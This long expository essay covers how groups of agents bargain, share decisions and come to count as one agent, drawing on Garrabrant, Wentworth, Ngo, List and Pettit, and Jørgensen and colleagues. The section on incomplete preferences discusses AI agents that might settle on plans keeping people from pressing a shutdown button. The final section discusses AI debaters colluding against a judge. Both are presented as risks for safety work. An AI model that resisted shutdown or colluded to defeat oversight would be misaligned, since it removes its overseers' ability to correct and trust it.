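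This works for the story as Garrabrant tells it, but in general the description must include how likely the job had been, as well as the fact that it was lost. With the utilities in the table, the couple prefer Atlanta as a fallback only if the chance of the job was above 5/9. If it was 50%, falling back on Boston scores 28 and Atlanta scores 27.5. If outcomes can include that much, almost any pattern of choices will satisfy independence, and the axiom does little to constrain what the couple do.

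Another objection is that the couple could do better with compensation. Suppose Bob can transfer utility to Alice one for one. If he loses the job, they could move to Boston and he could give her 2.5, leaving her with 6.5 and him with 1.5. Both would be better off than in Atlanta, where they would get 6 and 1. Garrabrant accepts that if members can transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise the total at that rate and then share it. He used where to live as his example because spouses can't easily compensate each other for such a big decision. The case for geometric rationality is therefore weaker for companies that can pay each other than for couples or one person's conflicting desires.

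Other critics accept the couple's choices but don't think those choices express a preference. They would call the rule a decision procedure, like a voting system, which can be useful without having the consistency we expect from one person's preferences. Garrabrant asks why Bob should be capable of having preferences if the couple isn't. The dispute is partly about words, but the label affects what we can predict. If we know that an expected utility maximiser prefers Boston to Atlanta, we can predict how it will choose between them in new situations. To predict the couple's choice, we would also need to know what else might have happened.

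A more damaging objection concerns series of choices. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and after either result the coalition can give Alice and Bob 10 each. If the coin lands heads, it can instead give Alice 14 and Bob 7, and if it lands tails, it can give Alice 7 and Bob 14. A coalition that sees the result and then maximises the product of their utilities always picks the equal option, since 10 × 10 = 100 and 14 × 7 = 98. But Alice and Bob would each expect 10.5 if it always picked the unequal option, so being fair after the toss leaves both worse off in expectation. A coalition that adds their utilities with equal weights avoids this without planning ahead, because the unequal option totals 21 and the equal option 20 however the coin lands.

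A coalition that commits to a policy before the toss also avoids the problem, since the product of the expected utilities is then 10.5 × 10.5, or about 110. But after heads it must give Alice 14 and Bob 7, even though it could still give them 10 each. People who favour the product because it protects whoever is worse off may find this hard to accept. The coalition also has to decide which moment's expectations to use. If the coin landed before Alice and Bob met, it is unclear whether they should act on the bargain they would have made beforehand. Using the earliest possible moment avoids an arbitrary choice, but nobody knew then whether Alice and Bob would exist, so it may make no sense to ask what they could expect.

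### Committees that can't agree on a ranking

Unlike the coalitions discussed so far, which could always rank their options, the pizza committee in Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* has incomplete preferences. One member likes pepperoni, the other likes mushrooms, and the committee changes its order only if nobody objects. It will trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for one with both. But it won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza, or the reverse.

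The committee isn't indifferent between the two pizzas. If it were, adding a free drink to the mushroom pizza would make that the better choice, but the pepperoni lover may still veto it. No single utility function can represent a committee that behaves this way. Even so, no series of trades can return the committee to where it began with less money, because it accepts a change only if the change makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

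Wentworth gives a more general result. If an agent chooses among finitely many options and its preferences contain no cycles, some committee with a unanimity rule has the same preferences. To construct the committee, we place the options in a space with one axis for each member, so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first is at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one. The *order dimension* is the smallest number of axes that works, and two are enough for the pizzas.

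Markets are a more realistic example. Traders exchange goods when both sides gain, but they don't agree to give their wealth to one another. Two markets with the same traders and prices can therefore behave differently if past trades distributed the wealth differently. According to Wentworth, such a market can be impossible to exploit even though it has no utility function of its own.

The model covers only choices without risk, and it doesn't always determine what the committee does. If a waiter offers a committee with no pizza a choice between pepperoni and mushroom, both members would accept either, but their shared preferences don't settle which to take.

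### Contracts that complete the ranking

Wentworth later changed his mind about such committees. The change followed a public debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and a conversation with Nate Soares the next morning, both of which *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* retells. Wentworth and David Lorell then argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that a committee with gaps in its preferences misses gains that its members could secure with a contract. They put themselves on the committee:

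| Member | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

John and David receive a few random offers to exchange their current pizza for another, and either can veto an exchange. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

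Suppose each gives up his veto. If, over many evenings, this produces ten extra moves from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, they eat anchovy as often as before, but eat pepperoni instead of mushroom ten times. Each gains 10 units of utility in total. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, the contract can randomise whether each gives up his veto, with probabilities that keep the expected amount of anchovy the same. Like Dai's merging AIs, the members use chance to make the deal acceptable to both.

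The argument applies whenever the committee prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. Wentworth and Lorell show that if no such case remains, a utility function can represent the committee's choices. They conclude that members will keep making contracts until the committee has a utility function. They add that if such cases exist in real markets, somebody could earn money by arranging the missing contracts.

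They present this as a sketch and list several weaknesses. The members ignore the future when they accept or veto an exchange, but consider it when they sign the contract. They also need similar beliefs about which offers will come, although bets or insurance might help if they disagree. Their bargaining over the contract can also fail. Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns a ranking of pizzas, not of lotteries. It therefore gives the coalition a reason to have complete preferences, but doesn't show that those preferences must satisfy independence, the axiom Diamond and Garrabrant reject.

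### Planning with incomplete preferences

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) disputes the claim that gaps in an agent's preferences make it do worse. This matters for the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to build AI systems that have no preference about when people shut them down, so that they won't use resources to influence when that happens. If capable agents always fill the gaps in their preferences, this safeguard might not last.

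Petersen's agents can choose either option when they have no preference, whereas Wentworth's committee keeps what it has. This makes Petersen's agents easier to exploit. For example, a mule might be unable to rank either a large bale of hay or a slightly smaller one against a bucket of water. It might then swap the large bale for the water and the water for the smaller bale, and end up with less hay than it started with.

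Petersen's rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, prevents this by making the agent consider its past options. From the plans that are acceptable now, the agent picks one that wasn't worse than any of the others at an earlier stage. So once the mule has given up the large bale, it won't accept the small one. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and plans ahead never chooses a plan it ranks below another available plan, even under uncertainty.

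But a mule that always refuses the small bale after taking the water seems to prefer the water, so the rule might be filling the gap in its preferences without our noticing. Petersen replies that the mule could have chosen either the large bale or the water at the start. Once it is walking towards the water we can predict where it will stop, but this doesn't mean that it preferred water all along, and it might choose hay the next day. Options the agent didn't foresee can force some of its later choices, but only to a limited extent. Petersen shows that if the options fall into several groups that the agent can't rank against one another, at least one option from each group always remains open to it.

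In the discussion that followed, Wentworth objected that shutdown depends on how the agent behaves after it has picked a plan. If it then acts as though its preferences were complete, it might settle on a plan that keeps people from pressing the shutdown button. Petersen answered that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions to prevent this. Another participant argued that Petersen's agent avoids losses because its plan already includes the trades that Wentworth and Lorell's members would make by contract. Both sides thus expect a competent coalition to plan ahead rather than just veto one exchange at a time, but they disagree about whether this amounts to completing its preferences.

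Risk raises a further problem for committees that can't rank every outcome. Suppose the pepperoni lover and the mushroom lover can place one of two orders before tossing a coin. The first brings pepperoni on heads and mushroom on tails. The second swaps the pizzas and adds a free drink either way. Before the toss, both members prefer the second order, because it gives each of them the same even chance of their favourite pizza, plus a drink. But whichever way the coin lands, one of them would rather have placed the first order, so the committee can't rank the two results. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that in cases like this a rational agent must prefer the gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes. The committee should therefore place the second order, and it has to vote before the coin lands, while both members still want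 it.

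## Will members tell the truth and keep the agreement?

Voting before the coin lands helps the pizza committee only if its members vote honestly and the loser accepts the pizza that arrives. Most of the rules discussed so far assume both. Economists call a procedure *incentive compatible* if each member does best by reporting their beliefs and preferences truthfully. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, Leonid Hurwicz introduced this idea in 1972.

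A weighted sum isn't incentive compatible. Suppose Mira and Jon rate four ways for the robot to spend the evening, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the robot picks the one with the highest total.

| | Mira | Jon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Half of each | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Mend the fence | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Laundry | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both are honest, the robot does half of each job. But if Jon gives everything except the fence a 0, the fence wins with 1.3, and he gets 1 instead of 0.8. Mira can get her evening of cooking in the same way. If both exaggerate, cooking and the fence tie at 1, and a coin toss is worth 0.65 to Mira and 0.6 to Jon. Both would do better if both were honest, but whatever the other does, each does better by exaggerating, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

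### What no procedure can do

A different formula wouldn't solve the problem in general. Gibbard's theorem, which Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, implies that with three or more outcomes, every rule except a dictatorship sometimes rewards lying. The theorem assumes that the rule doesn't use chance, that members might rank the outcomes in any order, and that any outcome can win. With two outcomes, a majority vote never rewards lying, because nobody gains by voting for the outcome they like less.

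A more elaborate procedure, with several rounds of offers and votes, doesn't help either. Suppose Mira and Jon each have a strategy in such a procedure that is best whatever the other does. We could program both strategies into the robot, ask Mira and Jon what they want, and let it play for them. They would then have no reason to lie to it. So an honest procedure can reach any result that a complicated one can reach in this way. Economists call this the *revelation principle*. To prove that no such procedure can reach a particular result, they only have to check the honest ones.

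Trade is difficult even when one person is selling one thing to another. Suppose it is Mira's turn to use the robot, and Jon wants to buy the turn. It is worth $40 to her and $60 to him, so any price in between would benefit both, but neither knows the other's value. Jon may claim that the turn is worth only $45 to him, and Mira may claim that she won't accept less than $55. If both do this, no trade happens. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without money from outside. If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, the best procedure trades only when Jon's value is at least $25 above Mira's, which secures about 84% of the possible gains.

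The result applies only when the gains from trade are uncertain, as Figueroa (2026) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*. If everyone knew that the turn was worth less than $50 to Mira and more than $50 to Jon, they could fix the price at $50. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the result also depends on assuming that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much money they have. If the traders are cautious enough about risk, they can trade efficiently even when their values are secret. Fully efficient procedures also exist if Mira and Jon commit to one before either knows what the evening will be worth to them, but Mira or Jon may want to withdraw after finding out.

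### Payments, cutting and random ballots

Payments can make honesty worthwhile even when there are many possible outcomes. The usual method, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each member the value the others lose because that member is present. Suppose cooking is worth $50 to Mira and nothing to Jon, the fence is worth $40 to Jon and nothing to Mira, and half of each is worth $40 to her and $25 to him. The robot does half of each, since that has the highest total, $65. Mira pays $15, because without her Jon would have had the whole fence, worth $40 to him instead of $25. Jon pays $10, the difference to Mira between all the cooking and half of each.

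Mira is left with $40 − $15 = $25. If she exaggerated to make the robot cook all evening, she would pay Jon's full loss of $40 and be left with $10. In general, she keeps the total value to both of them minus an amount she can't influence, so she wants the robot to find the highest total.

The $25 they pay can't simply go back to them, because a refund that depended on their reports could make lying worthwhile again. In a sale, the buyer pays less than the seller receives. Jon would pay Mira's value of $40 for her turn and Mira would receive his value of $60, so somebody else would have to supply $20. Members can also collude. If two of three housemates both claim that cooking is worth $1,000 to them, neither claim alone changes the outcome, so neither housemate pays anything. The method also favours richer members, because it measures everything in money.

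Cut-and-choose needs no money. Alice cuts the cake in two and Bob takes the piece he prefers. Each can be sure of getting at least half by their own estimate, whatever the other does, and neither has to reveal their tastes. But Alice may do better by using what she knows about Bob. Suppose that half the cake is chocolate and half is strawberry, that she likes both equally, and that he likes only strawberry. She can put slightly more than half of the strawberry in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and she gets nearly three quarters of the cake. The procedure is therefore not fully incentive compatible. It also doesn't work for things that can't be divided, such as a ticket or a house.

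With a random ballot, each member writes down their favourite option, and the robot draws one ballot and carries out the option on it. Members gain nothing by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the robot does what it says. Bahel and Sprumont's *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts* (2020) recounts Aanund Hylland's 1980 proof that when a group chooses among lotteries, this is essentially the only procedure that gives members no reason to lie and always chooses an option that is everyone's favourite, although members can have unequal chances of being drawn. But a random ballot ignores compromises, so Alice and Bob would again gamble for the whole cake instead of sharing it.

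### A parliament of moral theories

Members could avoid this by bargaining before the draw. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. They imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely they think it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

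In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Of her 100 delegates, 40 count only human welfare and want the pie. Another 30 also count the welfare of pigs but not clams, 10 count all animals, and 20 believe that eating pork is forbidden. If Kira followed the theory she finds most likely, she would order the pie. If she picked the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, which 50 delegates accept. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, which few delegates would choose first but none strongly opposes. Since every vote changes the odds, even a large party has reason to compromise with a small one.

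Newberry and Ord don't want Kira to end up with a dish that almost every delegate opposes, so they have the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. They suggest that we could also assume the delegates don't lie. This is possible only because the delegates are imaginary, whereas two spouses or two merging AIs would realize that there was no lottery.

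Real members could also break their promises. Suppose Alice and Bob agree to write "half each" on their ballots, but Alice secretly asks for the whole cake. She then expects 25 instead of 20, and Bob expects 10.

Newberry and Ord also discuss a problem that remains even when delegates are honest. If three equal parties rank options A, B and C differently, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Voting on each decision separately can then produce a series of decisions that every party considers worse than another they could have chosen. A single vote on everything Kira will ever do would avoid this, but nobody could work out the result.

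### Do shifting weights reward honesty?

Members may lie about their beliefs as well as their wishes. The cake bet is a counterexample to the view of one reviewer of Desai and colleagues, who thought shifting weights remove the motive to do so. Critch doesn't work out what happens if Alice lies, but we can calculate it from his rule and numbers. We keep the starting weights equal whatever the members report, and Bob honestly reports a 10% chance of red. Alice believes the chance is 90% but reports 50%.

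| Colour | Alice's weight to Bob's | Score for giving Alice everything | Score for splitting | Score for giving Bob everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 to 0.1 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Green | 0.5 to 0.9 | 15 | 28 | 27 |

The robot still gives Alice the whole cake if it is red, but now it splits a green cake instead of giving it all to Bob. By her real beliefs she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, up from 27 if she is honest. Bob's expectation falls from 27 to 0.9 × 20 = 18. Any report between 20% and 55% has the same effect.

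If Alice makes a false report, her weight after a red cake is five times Bob's instead of the nine times that honesty would give her. She still gets the whole cake, because she only needs more than twice his weight. The false report also leaves her enough weight after a green cake to get half of it. Honesty would be best if she wanted to maximise the expected logarithm of her weight rather than to get cake.

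Bob can use the same trick. If both report 50%, the robot always splits the cake and each gets 20, while a member who stays honest when the other lies expects only 18. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and if both lie, they end up with the equal split that the bet was supposed to improve on. In a real negotiation, the starting weights might also depend on what the members report, which would give them other ways to cheat. Critch expects that Alice might exaggerate how well she would do without an agreement so that Bob offers her a higher weight. He ranks incentive compatibility as the second hardest of six problems that his theory leaves open.

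A simpler procedure gives neither of them a reason to lie in this case. By default, Alice gets the cake if it is green and Bob gets it if it is red. The robot asks each of them whether they would rather swap colours, and swaps only if both say yes. Given their real beliefs, both prefer the swap, so they get the bet. Bahel and Sprumont show that such swaps are one of three building blocks for every procedure in which nobody gains by lying, when people may have any beliefs and rank three or more outcomes in any order. The other two are fixing in advance who decides in each event, and letting one member pick the event in which they will decide and leave the rest to another member.

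These procedures always carry out somebody's favourite option. In Bahel and Sprumont's example, Ann and Bob are choosing a site for an airport, and the choice may depend on a horse race. Ann rates three sites at 1, 0.99 and 0, and Bob rates them at 0, 0.99 and 1. No honest procedure of this kind can choose the middle site, though both consider it nearly perfect. They also prove that an honest procedure that is always Pareto optimal ex ante must have a dictator. The proof allows for every possible ranking, so a coalition may escape this result if it knows more about its members, as when the robot knows that Alice and Bob both prefer more cake to less.

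Members might also fail to see that honesty is best. Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, require honesty to be *obviously* best, meaning that its worst possible result is at least as good as the best result of any lie. Suppose that Ann chooses the site if one horse wins and Bob chooses if the other does. If Ann honestly names her favourite, Bob's horse might win and he might have named the site she hates. If she names her second choice instead, Bob's horse might win and he might have named her favourite. Her lie can therefore turn out better than the truth, although the lie never causes the better result. Panda and Pramanik prove that only dictatorships pass this stricter test. The test matters most for people who won't think through every case, and a capable AI system may not need honesty to be this obvious.

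### When the loser wants to leave

Even if everyone is honest, the loser of a bet may not want to keep to it. When the robot sees a green cake, Alice learns that the agreement will give her nothing. Suppose the loser can start a quarrel that ruins part of the cake and leaves each of them with 10. Alice will start one if the cake is green, and Bob will if it is red, so a bet that looked worth 27 to each of them is worth only 10.

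They can prevent this by making a smaller bet. If the loser gets a quarter of the cake, worth 10, and the winner gets three quarters, worth 25, nobody gains by quarrelling. Each then expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, which is less than 27 but more than the 20 they would get by sharing. The more a loser can gain by leaving, the smaller the bets the coalition can make.

Over time, the shifting weights themselves encourage people to leave. Partners often keep a promise that hurts them now because they want to benefit from the partnership later. But if Bob predicts badly, he loses influence over all the robot's later decisions. After two red cakes his weight is 1/81 of Alice's, so he has little reason to stay. Desai and colleagues' simulations show how suddenly a principal's prospects can collapse this way.

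An outside authority can sometimes make the loser pay. Obadia (2026), a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, argues that AI is sharply reducing the cost of negotiating and enforcing agreements. Kolt (2026) is more doubtful about agreements that AI agents carry out, because the incentives, monitoring and penalties that employers and courts rely on may not work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

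The members can also bind themselves. Alice and Bob could give the robot control that neither can take back, but then they couldn't correct it if it had misunderstood them. AI systems might be able to make conditional commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an agent that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other agent is committed to the same strategy. If both make this commitment, neither can gain by defecting, because the other would defect too. Each must be able to check what the other has committed to, and the ability to commit would also let them lock in incompatible demands.

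In larger coalitions, several members may leave together. An agreement is in the *core* if no subgroup could make all its members better off by leaving. In the earlier example with Alice's oven and two bakers, the Shapley value gives Alice $8 and Bob and Carol $2 each. This isn't in the core, because Alice and Bob could make the $12 cake without Carol and split her $2. The only division in the core gives Alice all $12, since she can always replace one baker with the other. A division that seems fair may therefore need enforcement, and a stable one may be very unequal.

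Sometimes the core is empty. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol can make $12 together, and any two of them can make $10. If they take $4 each, Alice and Bob can leave and take $5 each. Carol can then offer Alice $6 to leave Bob, keeping $4 for herself, and so on. To satisfy every pair, the three would need at least $15, so without a binding agreement somebody always has a reason to leave.

### Coalitional agency

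Ngo has proposed that we think of agents in general as coalitions of this kind, with a person, a company and an AI system all consisting of subagents that compete and cooperate and have subagents of their own. Ngo (2024), in *Coalitional agency*, asks what could make agreements binding inside a single mind, where there are no courts. He suggests that a later self might keep a promise it regrets, made by an earlier and more ignorant self, because if it ignores its past selves, its future selves have no reason to respect its own wishes. He compares this to how the United States has balanced the rights of the states that formed it against the advantages of central power.

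In 2025 Ngo compared four things that a group of expected utility maximisers could agree to become.

| What they form | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A complete policy | Pareto optimal | Doesn't cover problems they didn't foresee |
| A single expected utility maximiser | Satisfies the usual axioms | Inflexible, and doesn't show how to find out the members' utilities |
| A decision procedure | Flexible, and the members can actually carry it out | Members can manipulate it, and its behaviour is hard to predict |
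| An incentive-compatible decision procedure | Flexible, practical and resistant to manipulation | Hard to design, and its behaviour is hard to predict |

He favours the last. Mira and Jon can't foresee every evening, so they would do better to bargain over how to make decisions than over the decisions themselves. They could each take charge of certain rooms, for example, or draw lots for each job. Mira could instead let Jon decide everything if he promised to take her wishes into account. The robot's work might then be better coordinated, but she would have to trust him to keep caring about her wishes once he no longer needed her consent.

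For a more capable coalition, Ngo suggests a different mechanism for each part of a decision. Subagents form the coalition's beliefs through a *prediction market*, where they trade shares that pay out if some event happens. The coalition uses the share price as its probability for the event, and a subagent that trades on a belief it doesn't hold expects to lose money. Subagents choose actions by auction. Each bids for the right to carry out its plan and receive the resulting reward, so a subagent that exaggerates its plan's value pays too much. They choose values by voting, since no later observation will show which values were right. For this vote, Ngo favours Newberry and Ord's random ballot with bargaining, though he notes that it rewards members for starting from extreme positions to win concessions.

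Ngo's *coalitional agency hypothesis* is that expected utility maximisers who bargained over decision procedures would often converge on something like this. We could then treat the market's prices as the coalition's beliefs and the results of its votes as its goals. He counts Critch's result in favour of the hypothesis, because the result shows that members with different beliefs should bet their influence on who is right. But Alice's false report shows that such bets can be Pareto optimal without members being honest. A market works best with many small traders. If there are only two, each can gain by holding out for a better price, as Mira and Jon did over her turn with the robot.

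### Objections to the proposal

Ngo describes these ideas as speculative and hasn't formalised them. No theorem establishes when bargainers would choose markets, auctions and votes over other procedures, and one reader of the 2024 essay complained that it doesn't even specify what a goal is. The hypothesis therefore doesn't yet make testable predictions.

Another critic used the revelation principle to argue that the term "incentive compatible" doesn't help us identify which groups are agents, because any procedure becomes incentive compatible if we count the members' own strategies for lying as part of it. The critic would rather treat lying and mistrust as inefficiencies that make a group less like a single agent. This objection seems right about the definition, but Mira and Jon still have to choose a procedure, and some procedures waste less than others when people lie.

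A third objection is that a coalition isn't necessary, because a single agent could decide to listen to others and do whatever their coalition would endorse. Ngo replied that, by the same reasoning, economists could do without the concept of a company, since individuals could make separate contracts about everything. Companies are still a useful unit of analysis, because they have policies and internal politics that are hard to see in a list of contracts. The critic accepted that groups can be useful units but saw no reason to build them into the definition of an agent. Ngo's reply also doesn't explain why a powerful agent would keep listening to others when it no longer needed to.

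Ngo himself raises the problem of decay. The economist Robin Hanson has described how organisations "rot" as their departments become entangled and can no longer work separately. A coalition risks this if it lets every subagent influence every decision. If each of ten departments independently blocks 10% of proposals, only about 35% survive. Ngo suggests giving subagents clearly separate areas of responsibility or occasionally reorganising them, though they may not trust whoever does the reorganising. One reader thought strict boundaries could make matters worse, because subagents excluded from a decision look for ways around it, while those that can take part may find a compromise.

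## When does a collection of agents count as one agent?

The law treats a company as one agent that can own buildings, sign contracts and go bankrupt, even if its departments block most of one another's proposals. That doesn't settle whether we can also explain what the company does by giving it beliefs and goals of its own, a question AI has made more pressing. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, asks whether seventeen copies of Anthropic's model Claude are one agent or seventeen. It proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but we still have to decide when a bundle is coherent.

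The best-known account of groups as agents comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), List calls something an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are, has states that represent how it would like them to be, and can act on both. A company can meet these conditions through its accounts, its sales targets and its staff, even if no employee has read the accounts or cares about the targets. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that AI agents could form group agents of this kind, such as fully automated corporations. Somebody might set one up deliberately, or one might emerge as specialised AI services trade with one another.

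### The discursive dilemma

Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* uses a legal example to argue that a group can't just believe whatever most of its members believe. If it could, we could describe the members and leave the group out. In the example, three judges must decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the defendant was forced to confess.

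| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority inconsistently favors a retrial while rejecting both possible grounds for one. The court can vote on the conclusion and grant the retrial, or vote on the two grounds and refuse it.

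Pettit calls the general problem the *discursive dilemma*. It affects any group that gives reasons for its decisions and has to stand by them later. If a court has already ruled on the evidence and on the confession, it must either contradict those rulings or refuse a retrial that two of its three judges want. Pettit and List think a group that chooses consistency has judgements of its own, since we can't infer them from what most of its members think.

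The gap can be even wider. Suppose any one of three legal grounds is enough for a retrial, and each of three judges accepts a different one. All three want a retrial, but if the court votes on each ground separately, it rejects every ground by two to one and refuses the retrial. Its decision goes against their unanimous wish, which Harsanyi's Pareto condition forbids. But the judges agree for conflicting reasons, much as the people of Mongin's country L did about the bridge.

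A better voting rule can't remove the dilemma altogether. *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* summarises an impossibility theorem by List and Pettit. When propositions are connected as they are in the judges' case, no rule can meet four conditions at once: accepting any consistent set of opinions from each member, giving every member the same influence, treating every proposition alike, and always producing a complete and consistent set of judgements for the group. Voting on the grounds avoids the contradiction by treating the grounds differently from the conclusion.

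Some philosophers reply that we still need to look at the individuals. Judge A can get the retrial by falsely voting that the confession was forced, which gives that ground a majority of two to one. The court's stated belief about the confession would then result from one judge's tactics, and we couldn't explain it by treating the court as a single mind. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the dilemma and finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that we expect individuals to be more consistent than majority voting can be, and that this is a problem for people who design institutions, not evidence of group minds.

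The dilemma shows that a consistent coalition needs some procedure beyond counting votes, but it doesn't establish whether a particular group behaves like an agent.

### A test based on prediction

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes testing whether a group is one agent by comparing two causal models. The detailed model contains every member, with its own decisions and utility function. The simple model replaces some or all of the members with a single agent that has one utility function. A translation matches changes we could make in the detailed model to changes in the simple one. The group counts as one agent if, after every change that the translation covers, both models predict the same probabilities for the results.

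The changes matter because many goals fit the same past behaviour. Someone who walks down the high street every morning may want to reach the bakery or may just like the street. If we close the street and they take another route to the bakery, we learn that the bakery was their goal.

The definition has to exclude trivial cases. A rock behaves exactly like an agent that is indifferent to everything, so describing it as one is accurate but yields no useful predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if it follows different policies in at least two situations.

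The main example is an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither tries to get the reward itself.

Suppose the actor can go through the left door or the right door. The left door leads to the kitchen with probability 0.2 and the right door with probability 0.7. Otherwise, each door leads to the hall. The system receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in the kitchen and 0.1 in the hall. The critic's best prediction for the left door is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and for the right door it is 0.66, so the actor goes right. If we swap the chances of reward in the two rooms, the critic's predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor goes left.

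A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities in the example, so the pair passes the test and counts as one agent whose utility is the reward. This also explains how the system as a whole can steer towards the better room, even though an existing method for reading incentives off a causal diagram implied that neither the actor nor the critic had any incentive to influence which room they ended up in.

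However, the simple model has no critic, so it can't represent changes to the critic. If someone replaced the critic with one that always overrated the left door, the actor would go left whatever the rewards were. The pair counts as one agent with respect to changes in the rooms and rewards, but we need the detailed model to predict what happens when someone tampers with a part.

Whether two agents with the same goal count as one agent depends on how they reason about each other. Suppose Alice and Bob both get 2 if they meet at the Bach concert, 1 if they meet at the Stravinsky concert, and 0 if they miss each other. A single agent that controlled both of them would always send them to Bach. But if each expects the other to be at the Stravinsky concert, each does best by going there, so treating them as a single agent gives the wrong prediction. They would count as one agent if each chose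 on the assumption that the other would adapt.

### Countries as single agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a group behaves like a single agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country voted on how much to pollute. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution up to a point and were harmed by the world total. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict each country's new pollution level by treating the country as one agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate the citizens' preferences into the country's, and tested it on 500 others. The baseline prediction was that each country's pollution would stay the same.

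| Voting rule | Error of the single-agent model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

The first result is less impressive than it looks because the simulation's setup guarantees it. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which charges citizens for the losses they impose on others, a country picks the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. In this simulation, that total has the same mathematical form as one citizen's utility, so the country is exactly a single agent of the kind the researchers were looking for. The median voting result is more informative because it wasn't guaranteed in advance.

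Under the random dictator rule, also called the random ballot, each country follows one citizen drawn by lot. Once we know who was drawn, the country behaves like an agent, but a different one after each draw. Some of the model's error is unavoidable, because it predicts a single number without information about who will be drawn.

Ngo favoured this procedure, with bargaining added, for choosing a coalition's values. Without bargaining, the coalition won't have a stable goal we could use to predict its behaviour, even if its members are completely honest.

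Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and choose simple assumptions over realistic ones. They model agents that have already settled into an equilibrium. Agents that are still learning may cycle instead, and the present models don't cover this.

### When no collective agent can emerge

Developers may want to be sure that a group of AI systems will *not* become a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give a first theorem for ruling this out. It assumes that every change in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one, and has two further conditions.

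- The parts of the group follow fixed rules, which stay the same however the rest of the world works.
- The simple model keeps every detail of the information on which the group's decision depends.

If both hold, the group is not a non-trivial agent in the simple model.

A building might have a thermostat in each room that turns on a heater when the room is cold. If an electrician rewired the heaters so that they cooled the rooms, the thermostats would keep turning them on, whereas an agent that wanted warm rooms would stop. Adding more thermostats would not produce such an agent, because none of them ever changes its rule.

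The second condition prevents a group from seeming to change its policy when it hasn't. Suppose the heaters run at half power on cold days and full power on freezing days, but the simple model records both as "cold". If a harsher winter brings more freezing days, the average power on "cold" days rises, and the building seems to have changed its policy even though every thermostat still follows the same rule.

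One possible use is in AI debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a judge can find the truth. Debate fails if the debaters collude, and Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like theirs could help to rule this out. But the theorem is most reassuring about parts that have never adapted, and debaters are trained. If the model begins after training, the debaters' rules are fixed and the theorem may apply, even if they learned to collude during training. If the model includes training, their rules can respond to changes in the rewards, so the first condition fails.

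### Do the members gain by joining?

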